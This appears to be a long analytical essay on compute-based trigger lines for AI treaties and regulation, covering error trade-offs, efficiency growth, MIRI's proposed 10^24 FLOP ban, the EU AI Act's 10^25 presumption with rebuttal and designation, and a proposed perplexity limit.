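The two rules agree if efficiency is independent of run size. The probability p already accounts for how seldom small runs break the cap, so adding a thousand tiny runs would change the shares in this formula and the shape of the curve, but not the best line.

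They no longer match if developers comply on purpose. If nine in ten of those who would have gone over the cap cancel the run instead, the odds that a remaining run of any given size is over the cap are a tenth of what the bell curve implies. A theorem of Elkan's gives the general correction for a change of this kind. The 99% line would now suit only a drafter who thought a missed violation 990 times as bad as a false alarm. One who still thought it 99 times as bad should move to about the 91% line, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This calculation assumes that the remaining violators are a random tenth of the original ones, but determined cheats may not be a random sample.

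### What a year's delay does to the line

All the figures so far describe a single date. Suppose the drafters agree on a line but a year passes before it takes effect, while the cap stays where it was. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth, the median developer gains one power of ten. The 80% interval, from 2 to 50 times, covers log10(50/2) = 1.40 powers of ten and is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of 1.40/2.56, or about 0.545. Combining it with the spread among developers gives

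√(0.63² + 0.545²) = 0.83,

and the 99% line becomes

log10 T = 26 − 1 − 2.33 × 0.83 = 23.06,

or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is thirty times lower than before. Growth itself accounts for a factor of ten, and not knowing how fast growth will be accounts for the other factor of three. The smallest run in the example is fifteen times larger than the new line, so inspectors would flag all 200.

If the drafters leave the old line in place, it gradually stops being a 99% line. The table assumes that efficiency grows at a constant but unknown rate.

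| Time since drafting | Share of developers the old 99% line covers | Where a 99% line would now be (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 months | 97% | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 6 months | 92% | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| 1 year | 71% | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 34% | 1.2 × 10^21 |

After a year, the old line covers 71% of developers. By the q/(1 − q) rule, that amounts to treating a missed violation as only 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, a change nobody would have decided on. The 71% is also an average over very different outcomes. If efficiency has only doubled, the old line still covers 97% of developers, but if efficiency has grown fiftyfold, it covers 36%. Growth in shared methods affects all developers at once, so the errors are correlated, and a treaty could miss few violators in its first year or most of them.

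A review updates the line using measured growth, whereas a schedule of reductions written in advance relies on a forecast. If inspectors established after a year that efficiency had grown exactly tenfold, the 99% line would need to fall only to 3.4 × 10^23, because the uncertainty of 0.545 would be gone. A schedule fixed at signing has to lower the line to 1.2 × 10^23 to give the same protection.

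How often the parties need to hold reviews depends on which estimate of progress they believe. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. It calculates how much growth in compute would have produced the yearly rise in time horizons, then subtracts the actual growth in compute. This leaves an efficiency gain of about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. At that pace, the old 99% line still covers about 90% of developers after a year. At the 2.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, it covers 97%, and an annual review would be ample. They attribute 88% of the gains since 2012, on a logarithmic scale, to methods whose advantage grows with compute, so progress could be slower still under a treaty that held runs at a constant size.

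The most efficient training methods matter more to a cautious trigger line than the median ones do, and the evidence on how fast they improve conflicts. Ho and colleagues found that the best methods available at each date improved about ninefold a year, faster than the sixfold they found for the most capable models. Zhang and colleagues found much less change. They fitted 98th-percentile curves to one period's models and tested them on the next period's, usually three months later. In four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Most later models, released up to March 2026, also fell below the old curves.

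That is hard to reconcile with tenfold growth a year, at least for openly published models. But a two-point drop in coverage, from 98% to 96%, would put twice as many models above the curve as the drafters intended and lower the implied harm ratio from 49 to 24. On MATH Level 5 the curve kept rising, mostly at the high-compute end, where a treaty would apply. A cap on mathematical ability would therefore need more frequent reviews than a cap on general knowledge.

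If a treaty defined the line relative to the largest training run to date, nobody would have to revise a number. Kumar and Manning forecast that, through 2028, 14 to 16 models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, which would give inspectors a steady workload. For a fixed cap, however, the line has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and this rule would raise it whenever somebody trained a larger model.

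The parties could also agree to hold a special review whenever progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting this on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. On real data, it gave an estimate that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just short of the twofold change that counted as a detection. Such a method could reasonably be used to call a meeting of experts. If it lowered the trigger line automatically, inspectors could end up flagging additional lawful runs for no reason in more than a third of periods without an acceleration.

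## A deliberately cautious line: MIRI's proposed ban above 10^24 operations

A treaty can also forbid the compute itself instead of capping capability. MIRI's governance team drafted such a treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely.

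### What the agreement forbids

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The last rule is mainly for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many are free to download, so nobody could recall them. Under the rule, people could keep using these models but not improve them much.

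In the middle band, inspectors see the code and the training data, and a new international technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Someone cheating with 16 unmonitored H100s, running at half their top speed, could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

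The technical body would test models from the middle band to learn whether the lines should move. Its director could move them at once if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues see this requirement as protection against pressure to relax the lines, but it also lets either government block a permanent reduction when a line has become too high. Full review conferences would happen only every three years, and even if efficiency only triples each year, it would grow 27-fold between conferences.

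### Why the line is so low

The drafters would prefer to limit capability directly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already described compute thresholds as a stand-in for capability limits. Direct limits are difficult because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and afterwards it may be too late. *The Closing Window* explains that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and that no known method can prove to a rival that all of them have been deleted.

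In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI argues for a low number in four steps:

1. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a model that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't settle the question, because they hold only while methods and data stay the same.
2. The best models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. By late 2025, companies were saying they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons.
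3. Training will become more efficient before the agreement takes effect, which the authors expected to take one to two years. They cite an estimate of threefold a year and add that recent data suggest a faster pace.
4. A line that is too low wastes a great deal of value, but one that is too high could be catastrophic. A driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but not how far away, should brake.

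These are good reasons for caution, but they don't justify 10^24 in particular. The fog argument would support 10^23 or 10^21 just as well. MIRI seems to have chosen 10^24 because it is a little below the compute used for strong 2025 models that it considered safe, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

That leaves only a fourfold margin for better methods. If efficiency triples every year, developers will use up the margin in about 15 months and could then train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 without crossing the line. A month after publishing the draft, MIRI estimated a rate of 60-fold a year, which might apply until a treaty takes effect. At that rate, the margin would last four months. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still keeps all three thresholds unchanged.

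### What the ban catches

A run of 10^24 FLOP cost roughly a million dollars in late 2025, so the ban would apply well beyond the richest companies. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI says that even the frontier models of the time, which used far more compute, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the European Union's threshold is ten times higher and California's a hundred times higher, and that governments might reject the proposal for that reason alone. The proposal is also stricter because it would ban models above its threshold, while those laws only impose duties on them. The commenter suspected that legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility rather than through safety analysis, and someone replying from MIRI's side agreed that the post could add that analysis.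 This explains why the thresholds differ, but not why a government would accept the lower one. MIRI's answer is that political will is often missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it.

Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement gives up beneficial AI. But the ban applies only to new training. Hospitals, companies and private users could keep the models they had, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and specialised projects could apply for an exception. The main loss would be better general-purpose models, whose value is as uncertain as their danger.

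### A breach without a dangerous model

When a treaty caps capability, a training run flagged for its compute is only grounds for suspicion, but under MIRI's rule an unauthorised run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is itself a breach, even if the government can show that its model is harmless. The draft states that such training "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

If all declarations are truthful, this rule ends false accusations about compute, because inspectors measure what the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage. They cite the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests as a precedent, and argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The rule also eliminates missed violations, but only by definition, since a developer who trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP has not broken the ban. Only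 the inspectors' power to pause runs in the middle band could stop such a project.

The uncertainty about what capability a given amount of compute produces is as large as before. In the worked treaty, all 200 declared runs are above 10^24 operations. If the dangerous models are those with an effective compute above 10^26, a ban at 10^24 prevents about 15 dangerous models and 185 harmless ones. In a treaty based on flags, those 185 would be false alarms that the inspectorate would have to account for. Under the ban, law-abiding developers would never start the runs, so the records would show perfect compliance. The loss in each case would also be greater than from a false alarm, because a ban always stops the whole project.

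The ban therefore shifts the harm from people who would be falsely accused to people whose harmless projects never happen. This may be better, since false accusations between nuclear powers are more dangerous than cancelled training runs. But the drafters still have to decide how many harmless projects they would give up to prevent one dangerous model, and without false alarms they have no data for reconsidering that decision.

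With a cap of 10^26 and a spread of 0.63, a developer would need to be 100 times as efficient as the median to exceed the cap while staying under the 10^24 line. That is 2/0.63 = 3.2 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one developer in 1,300 reaches. Under the earlier formula for the harm ratio, choosing this line means treating a missed dangerous model as about 1,300 times as bad as a forbidden harmless one. That ratio is modest for someone who believes, as the drafters do, that superintelligence could kill everyone. It is much harder to defend if the worst that a model just above the cap could do is help with a serious cyberattack.

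All this applies to the day the agreement is drafted. The next table shows the share of developers who could not exceed the 10^26 cap with a run of 10^24, depending on how long the agreement takes to come into force. The middle column uses Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth, with its uncertainty, and the last column assumes exactly threefold growth.

| Delay | Tenfold a year, uncertain | Threefold a year |
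|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 88% | 99% |
| 2 years | 50% | 95% |

After two years of tenfold growth in efficiency, the deliberately cautious line becomes the central estimate, and the implied harm ratio falls from 1,300 to 1. MIRI doesn't name a cap, and a higher one would keep the line cautious for longer. The calculation still shows that 10^24 is extreme only if the treaty comes soon or progress is slow. Once the treaty is in force, the line stays cautious only if something stops efficiency from growing.

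### Holding efficiency still

Scher and colleagues try to achieve this by restricting research on new training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. In the middle band, inspectors would check each run against a list of approved techniques, so a method invented in secret would be illegal to use there.

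These rules bring back the disputes that the compute ban removed. They restrict a training method if it would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. Deciding whether it would requires a judgement about efficiency, which inspectors can't observe. An accused government has five days to explain itself. A short-notice inspection requires the consent of both the United States and China, and no country has to accept more than twenty a year. If the suspicion persists, the agreement allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. A wrong accusation about research could therefore do far more harm than a wrongly flagged training run under a treaty where a flag only leads to questions.

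The restrictions would be unnecessary if a limit on compute were enough to slow research, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that most gains come from methods that work best at scale, which suggests that a limit would slow progress.

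The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counts inventions, while Gundlach and colleagues weight them by how much they improve efficiency. A compute ban might therefore slow efficiency growth without stopping it. Even slow growth could cause trouble in a halt meant to last decades, since efficiency that grows by a factor of 1.2 each year rises 38-fold in twenty years.

Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They admit that a handful of people working on a quite different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The halt is meant to allow time for safety research, but a ban on capability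 research would impair that work too. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* raises this objection to a similar plan in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that the two kinds of research overlap heavily.

Developers can also get more out of a permitted model by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't count as training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could derail rules based on training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study from MIRI's fellowship programme, found a more limited effect. Matching a model with ten times the training compute takes about 25 times as much computing in use, although the smaller model in the study's example needs only 14 times as many tokens. The gains level off in every period examined, so a model trained with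 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^25, but probably not one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain workable if drafters allow for this gain. Allowing for a factor of ten would lower MIRI's threshold to 10^23.

AI that does AI research is a greater threat to the plan. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that using existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so they left use largely unrestricted. *The Closing Window*, published by MIRI in August 2026, warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research, and reports that companies are racing to reach that point. A model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. If the models that exist when the agreement starts can already improve training methods, inspectors would have to monitor how people use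 them, even on very small clusters.

Another commenter on the threshold post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence and concluded that no plan should depend on enforcing such a limit. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in under two hours. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers if they ever became powerful enough to be dangerous, or that it would be right to try.

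## The European Union's 10^25 line

The European Union already has a compute trigger, set ten times higher than the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban, and crossing it is legal. The AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies that put the most powerful models on the European market. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Because this is domestic regulation, a flagged company faces paperwork and supervision rather than an accusation that it or its government broke a treaty. The Act can still produce false alarms and miss models, and it includes a procedure for correcting each kind of error.

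### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Article 51 of the Act applies the extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the Union's executive, will apply these rules. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects the company to estimate the training compute before the main training run starts.

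The presumption covers only general-purpose models, so a system that only plays chess or predicts the weather is not covered, however much compute its training used. This exempts some harmless projects that a rule based on compute alone would flag.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The company must prove this, and can offer measured or forecast test scores to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It can't argue that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the argument, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

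The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include its reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. The company behind a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

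Article 51 lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the law gives it.

### What counts as compute

Even truthful declarations need rules about what to count. The Commission accepts any estimation method that a company believes is accurate to within 30%. That margin is about 0.11 powers of ten, much smaller than the spread of 0.63 in efficiency among the 809 models. Even if 0.11 were a full standard deviation, including it would raise the combined uncertainty only from 0.63 to 0.64.

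Which compute a company counts can matter far more. A company that trains on its own private synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, including any samples it threw away. It need not count failed experiments, or the compute used to train a teacher model whose outputs it distils into a smaller one. Erben and colleagues consider a model assembled from ten others, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. They would count only the largest, giving 10^25, while under the Commission's guidelines the company adds all ten, giving 10^26. Two honest declarations of the same model could therefore differ tenfold, more than the 4.3-fold difference from one standard deviation of efficiency.

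### How many models have crossed the line

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Four of them, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023, were public by the time negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The other 29 followed in about a year and a half, and the list ends in mid-2025. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold. Both counts are worldwide, so neither is the number of notifications the Commission has received.

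The estimates are also uncertain, and Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch often worked backwards from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models of known compute. Because the method ignores differences in efficiency, it can put a capable model over the line when its real compute was below it, which is a problem for anyone using the list to study errors.

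Erben and colleagues advised regulators to single out the ten or twenty most advanced models, and thought 10^25 was already too low for that. If ten to twenty of Epoch AI's 33 models belonged in the top group, the line's precision was between 30% and 61%. With the 165 models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028, precision would be between 6% and 12%. Their forecast ranges from 103 to 306 models, so it could be lower still.

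Erben and colleagues recommended raising the line to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. In mid-2025, the higher line would have flagged too few models. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. Claude Sonnet 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^25, and GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below the line. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, again far more than twenty. Erben and colleagues accept that any line will misclassify some models, partly because the Commission can designate models that the line wrongly excludes.

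### Why this line should rise when a treaty's should fall

Better training methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but experts want to raise the European one because the Act's standard for capabilities rises over time. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level, because a model has to be among the most advanced of its time.

If the leading developers' compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and everyone's efficiency grows tenfold, matching the leaders takes 4.5 times as much compute as it did a year earlier. The efficiency gain doesn't reduce that multiple, because the leaders benefit from it too.

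Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that pace, a line set at 10^25 in December 2023 to pick out the leaders would have to rise to roughly 10^27 after three years. A line meant to guard a fixed cap would have to fall over the same period, to 10^22 if efficiency grew tenfold a year or to about 10^24 if it only doubled each year. The European line has come to catch too many models. A treaty line left at 10^25 would instead miss models that exceed the fixed cap, so the Act's experience is no evidence that a treaty's line can safely be left alone or raised.

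### The dispute over the figure

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher figure in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch AI's list puts two models from Mistral, the leading French developer, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so both would fall below a line at 10^26. The independent experts wanted the same change, so the two governments' interest in it doesn't make them wrong. But governments whose companies are burdened by false alarms will tend to favour a higher line, and a treaty's drafters should expect similar lobbying.

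The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states in September 2025, and an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, although more precise criteria would make it easier to designate models that the threshold misses. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, despite requests from experts and governments.

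*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July. The Commission's consolidated text from the end of that month shows no change to the procedure for rebuttal and designation.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page of questions and answers, the Commission says it prefers to talk with companies first and use these powers as a fallback. The page mentions no accepted rebuttal and no designation. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A full list would help outsiders judge the line better than estimates from test scores do.

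### Two capable models under the line

When Epoch AI checked its own method, it found two models that a compute line would miss. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its test scores implied 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 2 × 10^25.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are more striking cases. The table compares them with models that Epoch AI places above the line, using scores that DeepSeek and OpenAI published when they released their models. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

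| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 50% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 65% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 3 × 10^24 | 59% | 39% |
| o1 | December 2024 | probably above 10^25 | 76% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | 72% | 80% |
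| o3 | April 2025 | probably above 10^25 | 83% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^24 | 80% | 96% |

R1 used about a tenth of GPT-4o's compute, but it did far better on both tests and came close to o1, then OpenAI's best public model. Seven months later, gpt-oss-120B came close to o3.

Reasoning training explains much of R1's lead over the older models. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model. It then trained R1 by having the model work through problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeeded. Erben and colleagues put this stage at about 20% of R1's compute, which is about a quarter of the compute used for the base model. On MMLU-Pro, the exam that Mertens and colleagues used for their 809 models, V3 scored 75.9% and R1 84.0%. By the slope they measured, that improvement corresponds to about 4.6 times the training compute. R1 therefore performed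 roughly as well as a model without reasoning training would have done with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European line.

Part of that gain comes from models reasoning for longer when they are used. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. The model scored 56% on AIME at the lowest level, 80% at the middle level and 96% at the highest, with no change in training compute.

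Distillation can also hide compute. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73% on AIME when DeepSeek trained it on answers from R1, and 47% when DeepSeek instead gave it reasoning training of its own. The Commission's rules would leave R1's training compute out of the smaller model's total.

It is less clear how much R1 and gpt-oss-120B themselves benefited from larger models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not done so deliberately, though its web data may have contained some of those outputs. OpenAI said only that it had trained gpt-oss using techniques informed by o3 and other advanced models. If larger models did contribute, R1 and gpt-oss-120B are weaker evidence of what a developer could achieve under a treaty that had prevented the training of those larger models.

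R1 also doesn't show that DeepSeek has unusually good methods. Mertens and colleagues ranked the company last of their ten main developers, though they didn't count reasoning models. An inspector who used that ranking to set a separate trigger line for each company would have given DeepSeek the highest of the ten, just as it released a model that would have triggered only a low one.

Whether the Act should have caught these models depends on which abilities matter. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, gpt-oss-120B answered 17% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 49%. Smaller models can store fewer facts, and longer reasoning does little to compensate. A regulator worried about mathematics or programming would call gpt-oss-120B a missed model, while one concerned with breadth of knowledge might not. There is a stronger case that R1 matched the most advanced public models of its day,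 at least in mathematics.

Neither release broke the law. R1 came out before the duties applied, and gpt-oss-120B came out three days after they began. Both models are free to download under open licences, and the Act exempts such models from some documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk. An open model under the line can therefore avoid both those rules and the extra duties.

### What rebuttal and designation can correct

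A company can rebut a false alarm by showing that its model is well behind the leading ones. As the word "exceptionally" suggests, this procedure suits a line that is usually right. If most flagged models are no longer among the most advanced, the Commission has to decide dozens of cases one by one, and raising the line would be quicker.

Another difficulty is that a company usually has to notify before training, when it has no model to test. Erben and colleagues expect it to rely on comparisons with existing models, but such forecasts will often be wrong if efficiency varies as much within a company as the 809 models suggest.

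A rebuttal can also turn a hit into a miss. In the worked treaty, the 90% line produced about 13 hits and 47 false alarms. Suppose a rebuttal procedure cleared 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the violators. About nine false alarms would remain, precision would rise from 22% to 57%, and missed violations would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. Most drafters would accept that trade-off, but it depends on the share of violators wrongly cleared. That share could be much higher than 5% if inspectors had to accept whatever test results a developer gave them, because a developer seeking an exemption benefits from a low score.

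Designation is the only remedy for models like R1, and it tends to come late. A company has no duty to notify the Commission of a model below the line, so the Commission will often learn what the model can do from scores published at its release. That may be early enough to impose safeguards on a service that runs on the company's own computers. If the model is open and people have already downloaded it, the Commission can ask the company to withdraw it, but this won't remove the downloaded copies.

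Both procedures work in Europe because companies want to sell there and the Commission has authority over them. Neither condition holds between rival states. To support a rebuttal, the Commission strongly advises companies to describe the model's architecture, its data and the techniques used to train it. A company would give this information to a regulator that must protect business secrets, whereas a government would give it to its main competitor, which would like to know the methods that make the model efficient. A state might therefore choose not to disprove a false alarm even when it could.

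In the EU, the Commission judges companies' rebuttals. It is not competing to build AI, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. If the United States and China judged each other's rebuttals, each would have reason to doubt the other's evidence and to keep the other's project restricted. A neutral body would help only if both governments trusted it with their secrets.

Designation would be harder still under a treaty. The Act covers models that companies place on the market, which outsiders can usually test. But a government could keep its most capable model for its own military or research use, so outsiders would have no test scores. A rival government might then have to rely on intelligence that it could not share.

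Even with good evidence, the rival would be accusing a state of breaking the treaty when that state had declared its compute honestly and stayed under the trigger line. The Act avoids this. When the Commission designates a model for its capabilities, the company's duties start once it is informed, and it has done nothing wrong by not meeting them earlier. A treaty could likewise require a state to stop using or improving a designated model without calling the state a violator. That would make designation easier to accept, but an efficient developer could exceed the cap once without penalty, and would already have the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

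## Adding a second test: the 2026 proposal to limit how well models predict text

Under the AI Act's rebuttal procedure, other evidence can clear a run flagged for its training compute. A treaty could make this routine by requiring a test of every flagged model and treating the run as suspect only if the model also fails.

### Two tests on the same 200 runs

Suppose the test catches 90% of models over the cap and wrongly fails 10% of those under it. In the worked treaty, the 90% line flagged 60 of the 200 runs, of which about 13.1 were over the cap and 46.9 were under it. The test then fails

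0.9 × 13.1 = 11.8 violators and 0.1 × 46.9 = 4.7 compliant runs.

Precision rises from 22% to 11.8/16.5, or 72%. The treaty still catches 80% of the 14.8 expected violators.

| Trigger line | Models tested | False alarms after the test | Share of violators caught | Precision before the test | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.2 | 20% | 65% | 94% |
| 90% | 60 | 4.7 | 80% | 22% | 72% |
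| 99% | 120 | 10.5 | 89% | 12% | 55% |
| None (test everyone) | 200 | 18.5 | 90% | 7% | 42% |

The 90% line without a test catches 89% of violators and raises 47 false alarms. The 99% line followed by the test catches the same share and raises 10.5. Moving the trigger line alone can't achieve this, because the test provides information about the developer's efficiency that declared compute does not. A violator is nine times as likely to fail the test as a compliant developer (0.9/0.1), so a failure multiplies the odds of a violation by nine. At the 90% line, a failure raises those odds from 0.28:1 to 2.5:1.

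At the 90% line, the test clears 1.3 violators along with 42 compliant runs, so it is worth using only if a missed violation is less than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. At the 99% line, the break-even ratio is about 65. Drafters who chose 99% because they think a missed violation is 99 times as bad should reject this test and look for one that catches more than 93% of violators. For drafters with a ratio of 9, the test raises the net benefit from 7.9 to 11.3 at the 90% line, and to 11.9 if they also lower the line to 99%, not counting the cost of testing another sixty models.

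All these figures assume that a model over the cap has a 90% chance of failing the test and a model under the cap has a 10% chance, regardless of declared compute. This is optimistic, because compliant models from large runs tend to be close to the cap, where a capability test is most likely to be wrong. If the test wrongly failed 25% of the compliant models above the 90% line, precision would be 50% instead of 72%. A test that only measured compute again would fail every flagged model and leave precision at 22%. Inspectors would have to establish the error rates on models of known capability, as seismologists calibrate their instruments with explosions of known size at nuclear test sites.

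### Perplexity as a yardstick

Leading AI companies are now debating a measurement that might serve as the second test. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure.

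A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Take a passage of three tokens, and suppose the model gave the tokens that actually appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and

perplexity = 64^(1/3) = 4.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and perfect prediction would give 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

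OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. If so, better prediction is the main source of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

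With the essay, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the recent pace, a developer would pass through Pachocki's window in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier pace. The acceleration may partly be a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern and that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

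The proposal is still a sketch of an agreement between companies. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

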